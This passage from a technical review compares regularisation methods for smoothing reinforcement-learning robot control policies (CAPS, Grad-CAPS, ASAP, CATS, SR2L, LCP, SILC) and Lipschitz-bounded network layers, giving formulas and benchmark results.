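With CAPS, the actions on the last three tasks hardly changed from step to step, as one would expect if the objection were right. The test put CAPS at a disadvantage, however, because Kobayashi took its settings from the official code without tuning them to the tasks, and concedes that better settings might avoid the problem. The temporal term may not be the cause, since the spatial term had five times its weight and σ was 0.2, which is 20 to 200 times the scale of the noise in the observations.

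L2C2 avoided the collapse but smoothed the actions only a little. It reduced roughness by 11 to 27% on three tasks, but roughness rose on Hopper, where the robot had learned a different gait.

L2C2 also penalises differences in the value function, the critic's estimate of the return from each state. Removing this penalty hardly changed the results. Kobayashi suggests that other features of the algorithm had already stabilised the critic. The penalty may also have done little for jitter simply because this value function does not take the action as an input, so smoothing it does not directly change which action looks best. *POISE*, by contrast, regularises the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

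### Neighbours for camera images

Random noise is a poor model of a similar state when the policy's input is a camera image. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nearby state that CAPS samples with Gaussian noise with an altered copy of the image. Some alterations change brightness, contrast, blur or pixel noise. Others rotate, shift or scale the image to imitate what the car's camera might capture a moment later.

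In simulation, this raised the share of completed runs from 59% to 87%. Multiplying the penalty by the square root of speed times reward, both scaled between 0 and 1, raised it further to 95%. This lets the car steer and brake more freely when its speed or reward is low. On a real track, with 15 attempts per agent, the completion rate was 73%, compared with 47% for plain SAC.

Cars trained with only the spatial term completed 84% of runs, against 65% with only the temporal term. Using only geometric changes in the spatial term gave 83%, while using only changes in appearance, such as brightness, gave 60%, about the same as no penalty. But as Cao and colleagues note, the cars were already training with randomly altered image textures to prepare for the move to hardware, which may have made further changes in appearance redundant.

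### Penalising changes of slope

CAPS penalises a steady change as heavily as a zigzag with steps of the same size. Compare two sequences of commands:

| Commands | First differences | Sum of their sizes | Second differences | Sum of their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 3 | −2, 2 | 4 |

The temporal term of CAPS is the same for both. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Grad-CAPS, which instead penalises the second differences of the policy's actions over three consecutive states. Grad-CAPS has no spatial term.

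Besides keeping its changes steady, a policy can reduce second differences by making every change small, which would bring back the over-smoothing. Lee, Cao and colleagues therefore divide by the net displacement over the two steps. With Δaₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁ and δₜ = aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁, the idea is

L = ‖(Δaₜ − Δaₜ₊₁) / δₜ‖

Dividing the second difference by the displacement makes the loss depend on the shape of the movement and not on its size. If a command rises by 15 and then falls by 10, the second difference is 25 and the displacement is 5, so the loss is 25/5 = 5. A rise of 3 followed by a fall of 2 gives the same loss, 5/1 = 5. Two rises, of 15 and then 10, give 5/25 = 0.2.

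The division becomes unstable when the displacement is close to zero, as in a perfect zigzag. The final formula therefore limits the factor with a hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1, and adds a small constant ε:

L = ‖Δaₜ − Δaₜ₊₁‖ · tanh(‖1/(δₜ + ε)‖)

This limit removes much of the normalisation when commands lie between −1 and 1, as they do in many benchmarks. A single command's displacement is then at most 2, so the factor lies between about 0.46 and 1. At displacements below 0.5, the factor exceeds 0.96, so the formula is close to the plain second difference and the policy can again lower its loss by making all changes small.

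In practice, Grad-CAPS still preserved more of the return than CAPS. With SAC on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, CAPS reduced the average change between actions by 39% but also reduced the return by 22%. Grad-CAPS reduced the change by only 10% and left the return intact. The result was clearer on a simulated humanoid, where Grad-CAPS was almost as smooth as CAPS (it reduced the change by 34%, compared with 39%) and its return was 13% higher. Both methods used a penalty weight of 1, which may not be the best choice for either.

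Lee, Cao and colleagues also tested Grad-CAPS on four more tasks, using four algorithms on each. It had a higher return than the unregularised agent in 14 of the 16 cases. It was smoother in 12, sometimes by a very small margin, and rougher in the other four. With TD3 on the cart-and-pole task, the average change between actions more than doubled, although it remained small. The smoothness scores measure first differences, which CAPS minimises, so they may understate how much zigzagging Grad-CAPS removes.

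### States with a common predecessor

CAPS and L2C2 use artificial neighbours, some of which may be states the machine could never reach. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) instead defines similarity through the dynamics. Its method, ASAP, treats as similar all the next states the machine could have reached by chance from the previous state sₜ₋₁, including the state sₜ that occurred. It then pulls the action in sₜ towards the average action over these states.

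This range is provably small if the noise in the dynamics is limited. If the noise never exceeds σ_ξ and the next state shifts by at most K_ξ per unit of noise, any two states in the range are at most 2·K_ξ·σ_ξ apart.

A training run records only one of the possible next states, so ASAP cannot compute the average directly. It gives the policy network a second output, π_P, which looks at the previous state and predicts the next action. A predictor that minimises squared error learns the average. The added losses are:

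- L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π_P(sₜ₋₁)‖², which moves the action towards the prediction while treating the prediction as fixed.
- L_P = ‖π_P(sₜ₋₁) − π(sₜ)‖², which moves the prediction towards the action while treating the action as fixed.
- L_T, a second-difference penalty based on Grad-CAPS.

Splitting the first two lets each have its own weight, so ASAP has three weights to tune.

Kwak and Hwang say L_T is taken directly from Grad-CAPS, but the formula they print differs. It divides the second difference by tanh(δₜ) + ε and squares the result. If a command rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.2, the Grad-CAPS formula gives 0.5 and theirs gives about 25. If the command rises by 0.3 and then by another 0.2, the Grad-CAPS formula gives 0.10 and theirs gives 0.05. Their formula therefore penalises reversals far more heavily, relative to steady changes, than the Grad-CAPS formula does.

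They compared ASAP with the earlier methods on six simulated tasks. The table shows Sm with PPO:

| Task | PPO | CAPS | L2C2 | Grad-CAPS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| Pendulum | 0.383 | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.336 | 0.318 |
| Reacher | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Ant | 1.497 | 1.259 | 1.459 | 1.121 | 1.092 |
| Hopper | 1.709 | 0.281 | 1.344 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
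| Walker | 1.764 | 0.565 | 1.686 | 0.342 | 0.345 |

ASAP had or tied for the lowest score on five of the six tasks, and had the highest return on LunarLander, Ant and Walker. On Hopper its return was 7% below that of plain PPO, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to too much smoothing where the robot has to react quickly. With SAC, ASAP was the smoothest on four tasks, and its returns were close to or above the baseline.

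Most of the improvement on Hopper and Walker came from the second-difference penalty. On Hopper, that penalty alone lowered PPO's score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding the comparison with the predicted action lowered it only to 0.179. On Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.541 and then to 0.345. The new pairing also has an effect of its own. When Kwak and Hwang trained finished SAC policies further with a predictor, Sm fell by 15% on average over four tasks and the return hardly changed.

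They also trained PPO with ASAP in Isaac Lab, a more realistic robot simulator, with randomly varied physics and sensor noise. They compared it only with plain PPO. A robot arm reaching for a target became 31% smoother, and its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. In a cube-lifting task, Sm fell by 60%, but the return varied twice as much between runs because some runs failed to learn the task properly.

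### Using only consecutive states

Two methods from autumn 2026 drop the artificial neighbours and the predictors and return to the temporal term of CAPS, in squared form. One of them, CATS, by Ahn and colleagues including Kwak and Hwang, increases the term's weight linearly from zero at the start of training to its full value at the end.

They also prove that the temporal term has a spatial effect. Suppose two states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal term pulls π(u) towards π(s′), and it pulls π(v) towards π(s′) as well, so the two actions move closer to each other. For a given s′, the argument has three steps:

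1. The average squared distance of the earlier actions from π(s′) equals their variance plus the squared distance of their mean from π(s′).
2. The average squared difference between two of the earlier actions, drawn independently, is twice their variance.
3. The average squared difference between the earlier actions is therefore at most twice their average squared distance from π(s′).

Averaging over all next states gives the result. If the temporal term is 0.01, the average squared difference between actions in states with a common next state is at most 0.02.

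The theorem covers states that share a next state, which need not be near each other. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often share possible next states, partly because the policy's actions are random during training. They measured sensitivity to random noise and found that CATS policies were about as insensitive as those from several methods with a spatial penalty, except with SAC on LunarLander.

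They also raised the weights of the temporal and spatial terms of CAPS separately, on Hopper and Walker. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing the temporal term alone preserved much more of the return. Kobayashi's objection therefore seems to apply more to the spatial term than to the temporal one. A likely reason is that keeping the same action for one more time step is often harmless, whereas the best action may be different in a random neighbouring state.

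The rising weight made a large difference in some cases. With SAC on Ant, the return was 4,251 with CATS, 3,656 with no penalty, and 2,572 with the full weight applied throughout training, although the last policy was smoother.

*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) leaves the temporal term as it is but changes how it enters the update. It computes separate gradients for the usual objective and the temporal term. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the temporal gradient that opposes the usual one. It then scales the remaining temporal gradient so that it neither is negligible next to the usual gradient nor dominates it.

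On Hopper, always adding the full temporal gradient to TD3 reduced Sm to 0.053, but the return was only 317. Removing the opposing part of the gradient raised the return to 3,078, with an Sm of 0.240. Plain TD3 still had a higher return, at 3,604.

### How the methods compare

Three studies tested the same four older methods on overlapping sets of tasks. Averaging their published scores over the tasks gives the following reductions in Sm relative to the unregularised algorithm. A negative number means the commands became rougher.

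| Method | PPO, Kwak and Hwang | PPO, Ahn and colleagues | SAC, Kwak and Hwang | SAC, Ahn and colleagues | SAC, Ko and colleagues | TD3, Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 37% | 31% | 9% | 21% | 13% | 33% |
| L2C2 | 3% | −7% | −4% | 1% | −4% | 1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 37% | 27% | 20% | 29% | 21% | 38% |
| ASAP | 43% | 32% | 28% | 45% | 6% | 16% |
| CATS | – | 56% | – | 70% | – | – |
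| DAMPER | – | – | – | – | 42% | 63% |

L2C2 barely smooths the commands in any of the studies. ASAP outperforms the older methods in the two studies from its own research group, but does worse than CAPS and Grad-CAPS in the separate test by Ko and colleagues. With TD3, part of the reason may be that the policy has one fixed action per state, so random actions add less variation and ASAP averages over a narrower range of next states. This does not explain the weak result with SAC, whose actions are random.

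The newest method ranks first in each study, but tuning may account for part of its lead. Ahn and colleagues searched for the smoothest setting of CATS that preserved the return, but ran the four older methods with settings collected for the ASAP study. Ko and colleagues show how much tuning can matter by training TD3 with only the temporal term at each of 20 fixed weights. On Hopper, the best weight gave an Sm of 0.714, while the four older methods scored between 1.287 and 2.427. On LunarLander, Ant and Hopper, some weights beat several of the specialised methods on both smoothness and return.

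Sensor noise narrows the gap in smoothness between methods. On Hopper with SAC, Ahn and colleagues found CATS 83% smoother than the unregularised policy without noise, but only 43% smoother at the highest noise level they tested. CATS still earned a higher return than the unregularised policy at that level, 1,846 against 1,114. On Walker with PPO, CATS was the smoothest method without noise, but CAPS, which has a spatial term that CATS lacks, was smoother at the highest noise level.

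## Penalties on the worst nearby state and on the policy's gradient

The spatial term of CAPS uses random neighbours, so it usually misses the direction in which a policy is steepest. One alternative is to search for the nearby state that changes the action most and penalise that change. Another is to penalise the policy's derivatives with respect to its input, which requires no neighbour. For small perturbations, both penalties measure the size of the policy's Jacobian in different ways.

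### The worst state in a small ball

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, search for the worst neighbour. Their method, SR2L (smooth regularised reinforcement learning), adds the following term, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss:

R = E_s [ max D(π(s), π(s̃)) ], with the maximum over all s̃ within distance ε of s

E_s is the average over the states the policy visits. The states within distance ε of s form a small ball around it. D measures how much two outputs differ, and its form depends on the network:

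- For a policy that draws its actions at random, D is the Jeffreys divergence. This is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), which measure how easily samples reveal that they came from one distribution and not the other. For two normal distributions with means μ(s) and μ(s̃) and the same variance σₐ², it equals ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖²/(2σₐ²).
- For a policy with one fixed action per state, D is the squared distance ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖².
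- For a critic, D is (Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a))², with the same action in both states.

With TRPO, one update runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy, record the states and actions, and estimate how much better or worse than average each action turned out.
2. For each recorded state, draw a small random perturbation δ.
3. Compute the gradient of D(π(s), π(s + δ)) with respect to δ and move δ a short way along it. If δ has left the ball, return it to the nearest point inside. Do this ten times.
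4. Hold the perturbed states fixed and adjust the policy's parameters to raise the usual objective and lower the divergence between the original and perturbed states.

Step 3 is projected gradient ascent. It needs a random start because the two outputs are identical at δ = 0, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the search would stay there.

The search moves farther when the policy is steeper. In Shen and colleagues' printed algorithm, each step is the gradient multiplied by 0.2·ε. With ε = 0.01 and the steep rule a = 50·s, a single step makes δ eleven times as large, which takes most starting points to the edge of the ball. With the gentle rule a = s, ten steps enlarge δ by only 4%. For a gentle policy with many inputs, the search therefore ends close to its random starting direction. It finds the true worst case mainly where the policy is steep, which is also where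 the worst case matters most.

Smoothing the critic affects the policy only indirectly. Suppose the critic is Q = −c·(a − 50·s)², which is maximized by the action a = 50·s. If c is small, Q is almost flat and the smoothness penalty on the critic nearly vanishes, but the maximizing action still changes just as steeply with the state. In practice the critic must also fit the observed rewards, which limits how flat it can become.

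### Effect on return

Shen and colleagues designed SR2L mainly to speed up learning. They expect good policies to be smooth because physical systems usually change smoothly from one state to the next. Ruling out rough policies leaves fewer candidates to search.

SR2L was tested with TRPO and DDPG on tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. For each combination, ten policies were trained from different random starting parameters for 500,000 steps each. With TRPO, SR2L raised the average return on all four tasks and reduced the differences between runs. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah it mainly improved the worst runs, while the best were about as good as before. With DDPG, both the policy penalty and the critic penalty raised returns, again with large gains in the worst runs.

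Shen and colleagues searched a grid of values for ε and λ but kept the other settings at their defaults, so SR2L received more tuning than the plain algorithms. Their results show that a penalty on the worst nearby state need not reduce return. They did not measure jitter, so the results do not show how much smoother the penalty makes the commands. With SR2L, the return fell more slowly when they disturbed the observations.

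### From the worst neighbour to the gradient

For a small perturbation δ, the change in a deterministic policy's action is approximately J(s)·δ, where J is the Jacobian. The worst perturbation of length ε therefore changes the action by about ε times the spectral norm ‖J‖, and the SR2L penalty approaches

max ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖² ≈ ε²·‖J(s)‖²

If the ball instead allows every sensor reading to shift by up to ε at once, the penalty still grows with ε², but a different norm of J replaces the spectral norm.

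For a random nearby state, rather than the worst one, the relevant norm is the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. If every reading receives independent noise with standard deviation ν, the average squared change in action is about ν²·‖J‖_F². For example, if a policy has two inputs and two outputs, and J has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral norm is 4 and the Frobenius norm is 5. The Frobenius norm is larger because it counts all directions instead of only the worst one. The two norms are equal when the policy has a single output.

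When the ball is small, its radius ε and the penalty's weight λ matter only through the product λ·ε². Shen and colleagues searched radii from 0.00001 to 0.1 and weights from 0.01 to 100. For a deterministic policy, this gives the squared norm an effective weight between 10⁻¹² and 1, and values near the lower end have practically no effect.

Searching a larger ball around a state can reveal steep regions that the gradient at that state misses. For example, a = tanh(50·s) is a smooth version of the on-off rule that policies learned in the tracking problem. At s = 0.05 its slope is only 1.3, so a linear estimate of the effect of shifting s by 0.05 is a change of 0.07 in the action. But shifting s to 0 changes the action from 0.99 to 0. SR2L with ε = 0.05 can find this drop from s = 0.05, whereas a gradient penalty responds to it only if the policy visits states in the steep region.

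### The LCP penalty

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) penalise the policy's gradient directly in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. They had noticed that policies trained with smoothness rewards also developed smaller gradients, although the rewards had no gradient term.

Their method, LCP, starts from a strict requirement: the length of the gradient ∇ₛ log π(a|s) must never exceed a constant K. This gradient shows how the log-probability of an action changes with the observed state. Finding its maximum over all states and actions is infeasible, so Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over recorded steps. They then turn the requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight, and K drops out because it no longer affects which policy is best. Training maximises

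J(π) − λ · E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ]

where J(π) is the expected return. Despite its name, a "Lipschitz-constrained policy" therefore has no guaranteed limit on its Lipschitz constant. A larger λ makes the policy less sensitive on average, but individual states can remain steep.

Most policies trained with PPO draw actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σₐ that is the same in every state. For these, the penalty has a simple form:

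1. Apart from a constant, log π(a|s) = −‖a − μ(s)‖²/(2σₐ²).
2. Its gradient with respect to the state is Jᵀ(a − μ(s))/σₐ², where J is now the Jacobian of the mean.
3. The drawn action is a = μ(s) + σₐ·z, where z is standard normal noise, so the gradient equals Jᵀz/σₐ.
4. Averaging its squared length over z gives ‖J‖_F²/σₐ².

LCP thus penalises the same norm as a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's actions at a state and at a random neighbour. In this respect it is closer to the spatial term of CAPS than to the worst-case search of SR2L.

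Because the penalty is divided by σₐ², a policy can also lower it by making its actions more random. Doubling σₐ cuts the penalty to a quarter even if the mean stays as steep. The extra randomness does not make a robot's behavior smoother if it carries out the mean action, as controllers usually do after training. Very random actions earn a low return, which limits how far a policy can reduce the penalty this way. If the noise shrinks during training, the penalty on the Jacobian becomes stricter, much like the rising weight that helped CATS. The Jeffreys form of SR2L also divides by the variance.

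### LCP on humanoid robots

Chen and colleagues trained simulated humanoids with PPO to walk at commanded speeds. They trained each version three times and tested it on 1,000 simulated robots for ten seconds. Action jitter is the third derivative of the policy's actions over time, and the return measures only how well the robot follows the commanded speed.

| Smoothing | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
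|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| LCP, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| LCP, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| LCP, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

With λ = 0.002, the value Chen and colleagues chose, LCP reduced jitter by a factor of 13 and energy by 42% compared with no smoothing, but also reduced the return by 10%. Smoothness rewards gave nearly the same return and energy, but more jitter. At λ = 0.01, the robots moved much more slowly, with an average joint speed of 2.75 radians per second instead of 10.65. LCP replaces several reward weights with one, but it still needs tuning.

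The penalty's effect also depends on which inputs it covers. Chen and colleagues' policy received a history of observations as well as the current one. When they penalised only the gradient with respect to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16 and energy from 24.57 to 35.18. The policy could still react sharply to its history, which changes as the robot moves.

They then ran LCP policies on real Fourier GR1, Unitree H1 and Berkeley Humanoid robots, with the same reward functions and λ. For each robot, action jitter on soft and rough ground was within 8% of its value on smooth ground. The hardware tests covered only LCP, so they don't show whether it transfers better than smoothness rewards.

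LCP's advantage in simulation also depends on how well the designer chooses the rewards. In tests by Panchal and colleagues, rewards on first and second action differences produced smoother leg motion than LCP did.

### Averages and outliers

A penalty averaged over states can leave the policy steep at a few of them. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, describe this problem in L2C2. The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case, but an average weights every state equally, so training keeps smoothing the policy where it is already smooth and does too little where it is steepest. Their revised version gives more weight to the states where the policy changes most. The same criticism applies to LCP and, in part, to SR2L, which searches for the worst neighbour of each state but averages over states.

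LCP's results with noisy sensors fit this account. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, trained simulated humanoids to cross uneven ground using a height map, then doubled the map's noise for the test. Humanoids with LCP covered an average distance of 5.8, against 0.1 with plain PPO. However, their action roughness score averaged 165 with a standard deviation of 861. This large spread suggests that most runs were fairly smooth and a few oscillated violently. Humanoids with plain PPO also barely moved when all sensors had only mild noise, so much of the gap may be because plain PPO had not learned to walk well.

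### From a stiffness limit to a limit on the Jacobian

LCP uses a single weight, with no physical meaning, for all directions. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) instead starts from a physical requirement, the stiffness with which a humanoid resists a push. Stiffness is force per unit of displacement. A compliant robot has low stiffness, so it yields when pushed.

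On many humanoids the policy does not set motor torques directly. It outputs target joint angles, and a simple controller in each joint acts like a spring and damper that pulls the joint towards its target. Let Kₚ be the stiffness of this spring. If an outside force turns the joint, the spring resists. But the policy also observes the new angle and may move the target. The combined stiffness is

K_eq = Kₚ·(I − α·J)

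where I is the identity matrix, J is the Jacobian of the actions with respect to the joint angles, and α converts actions into angles. Take a single joint with Kₚ = 100 and α = 0.25. If the policy ignores the joint angle, J is 0 and the stiffness is 100. If J = 2, the target moves in the direction of the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If J = −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150.

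He and Nakamura use this relation to turn a stiffness limit into a training penalty:

1. The designer sets the highest permitted stiffness of a body part in each direction. In one setting, the limit for the robot's centre of mass is 200 N/m in the horizontal directions and 20,000 N/m vertically.
2. The geometry of the limbs converts these limits into a matrix K_max of permitted joint stiffness.
3. The formula for K_eq converts K_max into a limit on J that differs between directions.

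The penalty is the square of any amount by which ‖L⁻¹·Kₚ·(I − α·J)‖ exceeds 1, where L is a matrix with L·Lᵀ = K_max. He and Nakamura call the method SILC, for stiffness-induced Lipschitz-constrained policy. The printed formula does not quite match its purpose, because for a single joint it limits the stiffness to the square root of K_max instead of K_max, which is stricter whenever K_max is above 1.

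SILC also differs from LCP in that its compliance limit can require the policy to be more sensitive to a sensor reading. LCP pulls J towards zero, which brings the stiffness towards that of the spring but never lower. To make the joint in the example softer than its spring, the policy has to respond to the joint angle, so a false reading of that angle also moves the target.

### Stability, oscillation and energy with SILC

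He and Nakamura tested SILC on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In simulation, 1,024 robots walked at random commanded speeds. The baseline had no action-jitter penalty and only a tenth of the usual reward penalties on joint speed, acceleration and torque, so it was probably rougher than a well-tuned controller. Scalar LCP, which sets one limit for all directions, penalised J when its norm exceeded 2.

| Policy | Action jitter (10⁴) | Joint-velocity jitter (10⁵) | Torque jitter (10⁵) | Energy (J) |
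|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.13 | 1.68 | 5.35 | 7.58 |
| Scalar LCP | 3.52 | 1.74 | 4.47 | 5.09 |
| SILC, compliant | 3.19 | 2.03 | 5.04 | 4.99 |
| SILC, stiff | 3.08 | 1.97 | 4.89 | 4.77 |

SILC reduced action jitter by about a quarter and energy by about a third compared with the baseline, but the joints moved less smoothly. Its advantage over scalar LCP is doubtful, because it had lower action jitter but higher torque jitter, and the small difference in energy is well within the variation between robots. He and Nakamura write that SILC used more energy than scalar LCP, although the averages they report for SILC are slightly lower.

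The stiffness limits changed how the robot yielded, but did not always produce the intended stiffness. Under a steady load of 40 N, a simulated hand with a limit of 1,000 N/m had a stiffness of about 1,000 N/m, but with a limit of 200 N/m its stiffness was about 400 N/m. The text and the caption differ on whether the compliant or the stiff robot returned to its starting position after a sudden push, so the evidence on recovery is unclear.

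On the real robot, He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5 kg weight that hung by a rope from the right hand. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with SILC, compared with 2.4 seconds with the baseline, and its vertical oscillation above 5 Hz had a tenth as much energy. When the robot stepped onto soft pads, its body's rotation rate was 48% lower with SILC than with the baseline, and its horizontal acceleration was 20% lower. These tests did not include scalar LCP, so the improvement may come from limiting the Jacobian in any way rather than from treating directions differently. SILC also constrains only the response to the latest joint angles, not to joint speeds or older observations. This may be a weakness, given how much jitter returned in LCP when the penalty left out the history.

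### Current use and computing cost

LCP remains in use on new robots. Shen, Cui and colleagues (*DAMP*, October 2026) added it to PPO to train the Noetix N2, a 33 kg humanoid, to cross stairs, kerbs and cobbles without cameras. They kept reward penalties on second action differences and joint acceleration, so LCP supplemented smoothness rewards rather than replacing them. They did not test the robot without LCP, so its contribution is unknown.

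The penalties differ in how much work they add to each training update:

| Method | Additional work for each state | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS, spatial term | Compare with the action in one random neighbour | No |
| SR2L | Ten search steps, then compare with the action in the neighbour found | No |
| LCP | Compute one gradient with respect to the input | Yes |
| SILC | Compute the norm of a matrix that contains the Jacobian | Yes |

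Every search step in SR2L requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Including the final comparison, SR2L adds about eleven pairs of passes, compared with one for CAPS.

LCP needs no search, but it has to compute the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the state, then differentiate the length of that gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Kobayashi and Yamanaka regard these second-order derivatives as the tradeoff for a penalty that suits almost any algorithm, and Ahn and colleagues say such penalties require a lot of computation. Using the log-probability saves some work because it is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient however many joints the robot has. The full Jacobian would take one pass per action component.

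The computation these penalties require is manageable in practice. The N2 policy, with LCP included, trained in five hours on one consumer graphics card. Like CAPS, these penalties do not slow the controller after training. Spectral normalisation, which limits the network's weights directly, is a substitute that requires less computation and avoids the memory needed for second derivatives.

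## Network layers with a fixed limit on sensitivity

A penalty such as LCP's makes a policy less sensitive at the states it visits in training, but the policy can still be highly sensitive at other states. Alternatively, the network's layers can be built so that their sensitivity cannot exceed a chosen limit, whatever values training gives the parameters. This limit holds for every input, including sensor readings that never occurred in training.

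### The product bound

Most policy networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. An activation function then acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A limit on the whole network follows in three steps:

1. If the input of a linear layer changes by δ, its output changes by Wδ. The length of Wδ is at most ‖W‖ times the length of δ, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm.
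2. ReLU, tanh and most other activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never enlarge a difference.
3. Each layer therefore enlarges the change it receives by at most its own norm, and K layers together enlarge it by at most ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same bound for the convolutional layers that process images. The product is easy to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but notes that it can be far too high.

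The product of the layers' norms can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant, partly because different layers can enlarge different numbers. For example, in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the first layer might multiply the first number by 4 and leave the second unchanged, while the second layer leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 4. Each layer has a norm of 4, so the product is 16. But each number grows in only one layer, so the true Lipschitz constant is 4.

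Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's own constant only if the direction each layer stretches most, after passing through the activation, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. They estimate that if these directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, every activation multiplies the overestimate by about π. With five linear layers, and so four activations, the bound is about 100 times too high. Real layers are not independent, so the error is usually smaller.

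The activations are a second reason the product of the layer norms can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which a network can compute with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. However, only one of the two hidden units is active at a time, so the slope never exceeds 1. *ExLipBaB* (2026) cites an earlier proof that no ReLU network can represent |x| if the product of its norms is below 2. In the ReLU networks trained on this function for that paper, the product averaged almost three times the true constant. Limiting the product therefore also rules out some policies that are smooth enough.

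### Spectral normalisation

The simplest construction divides each weight matrix by its own norm:

Ŵ = W / ‖W‖

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. Every layer then has a norm of 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise the training of image generators. They normalised the second network that a generator trains against, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

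The norm of W is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. Computing all of them at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches the norm. One repetition per update is usually enough, because the weights change little between updates.

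Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value of each layer at 1. The others can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a layer can pass on some features and suppress others. The drawback is that the network may be much less sensitive than the limit allows. In the two-layer example, dividing both layers by 4 gives a true Lipschitz constant of 0.25, although the limit is 1.

A fixed limit on each layer's sensitivity can also hinder learning, as Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. The directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up, so differences between inputs shrink as they pass through the network, and gradients shrink as they pass back through it during training.

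### Almost-orthogonal and Cayley layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and all its singular values are 1. Layers with such matrices avoid the shrinkage. Prach and Lampert come close to this by rescaling the columns of a freely trained matrix P:

W = P·D, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

The entries of PᵀP measure how much the columns overlap. If the columns are perpendicular, the formula divides each by its length, and W is orthogonal. If two columns of length 1 are identical, it divides each by √2, because an equal change in both inputs would otherwise grow by that factor. The guarantee holds exactly, whereas power iteration slightly underestimates the norm until it converges.

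Almost-orthogonal layers can express every orthogonal matrix and many others, but not every matrix with a norm of at most 1. For example, no choice of P gives a layer that leaves one number unchanged and halves the other. The columns of that layer's matrix would be perpendicular, so the formula would rescale the second column to length 1.

Cayley layers are exactly orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start from any square matrix B and compute

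W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = B − Bᵀ

With two inputs, A has zeros on its diagonal and t and −t off it, and W is a rotation by twice the arctangent of t, which is a quarter turn when t = 1. No value of t gives an exact half turn or a mirror reflection. In general, the formula yields every orthogonal matrix except those that exactly reverse some direction. Multiplying W by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s can produce these missing matrices, but Trockman and Kolter saw no benefit from choosing the signs at random.

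More seriously, a square Cayley layer cannot weaken an unimportant input. Only the activations, or a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, can do that. The matrix inverse also slows training, and the computation required grows with the cube of the layer's width.

Even with orthogonal weights, ReLU discards part of the signal. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) replaces it with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups and so keeps all of them. Sorting in pairs is enough to represent |x| while every layer has a norm of at most 1.

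### The Sandwich layer

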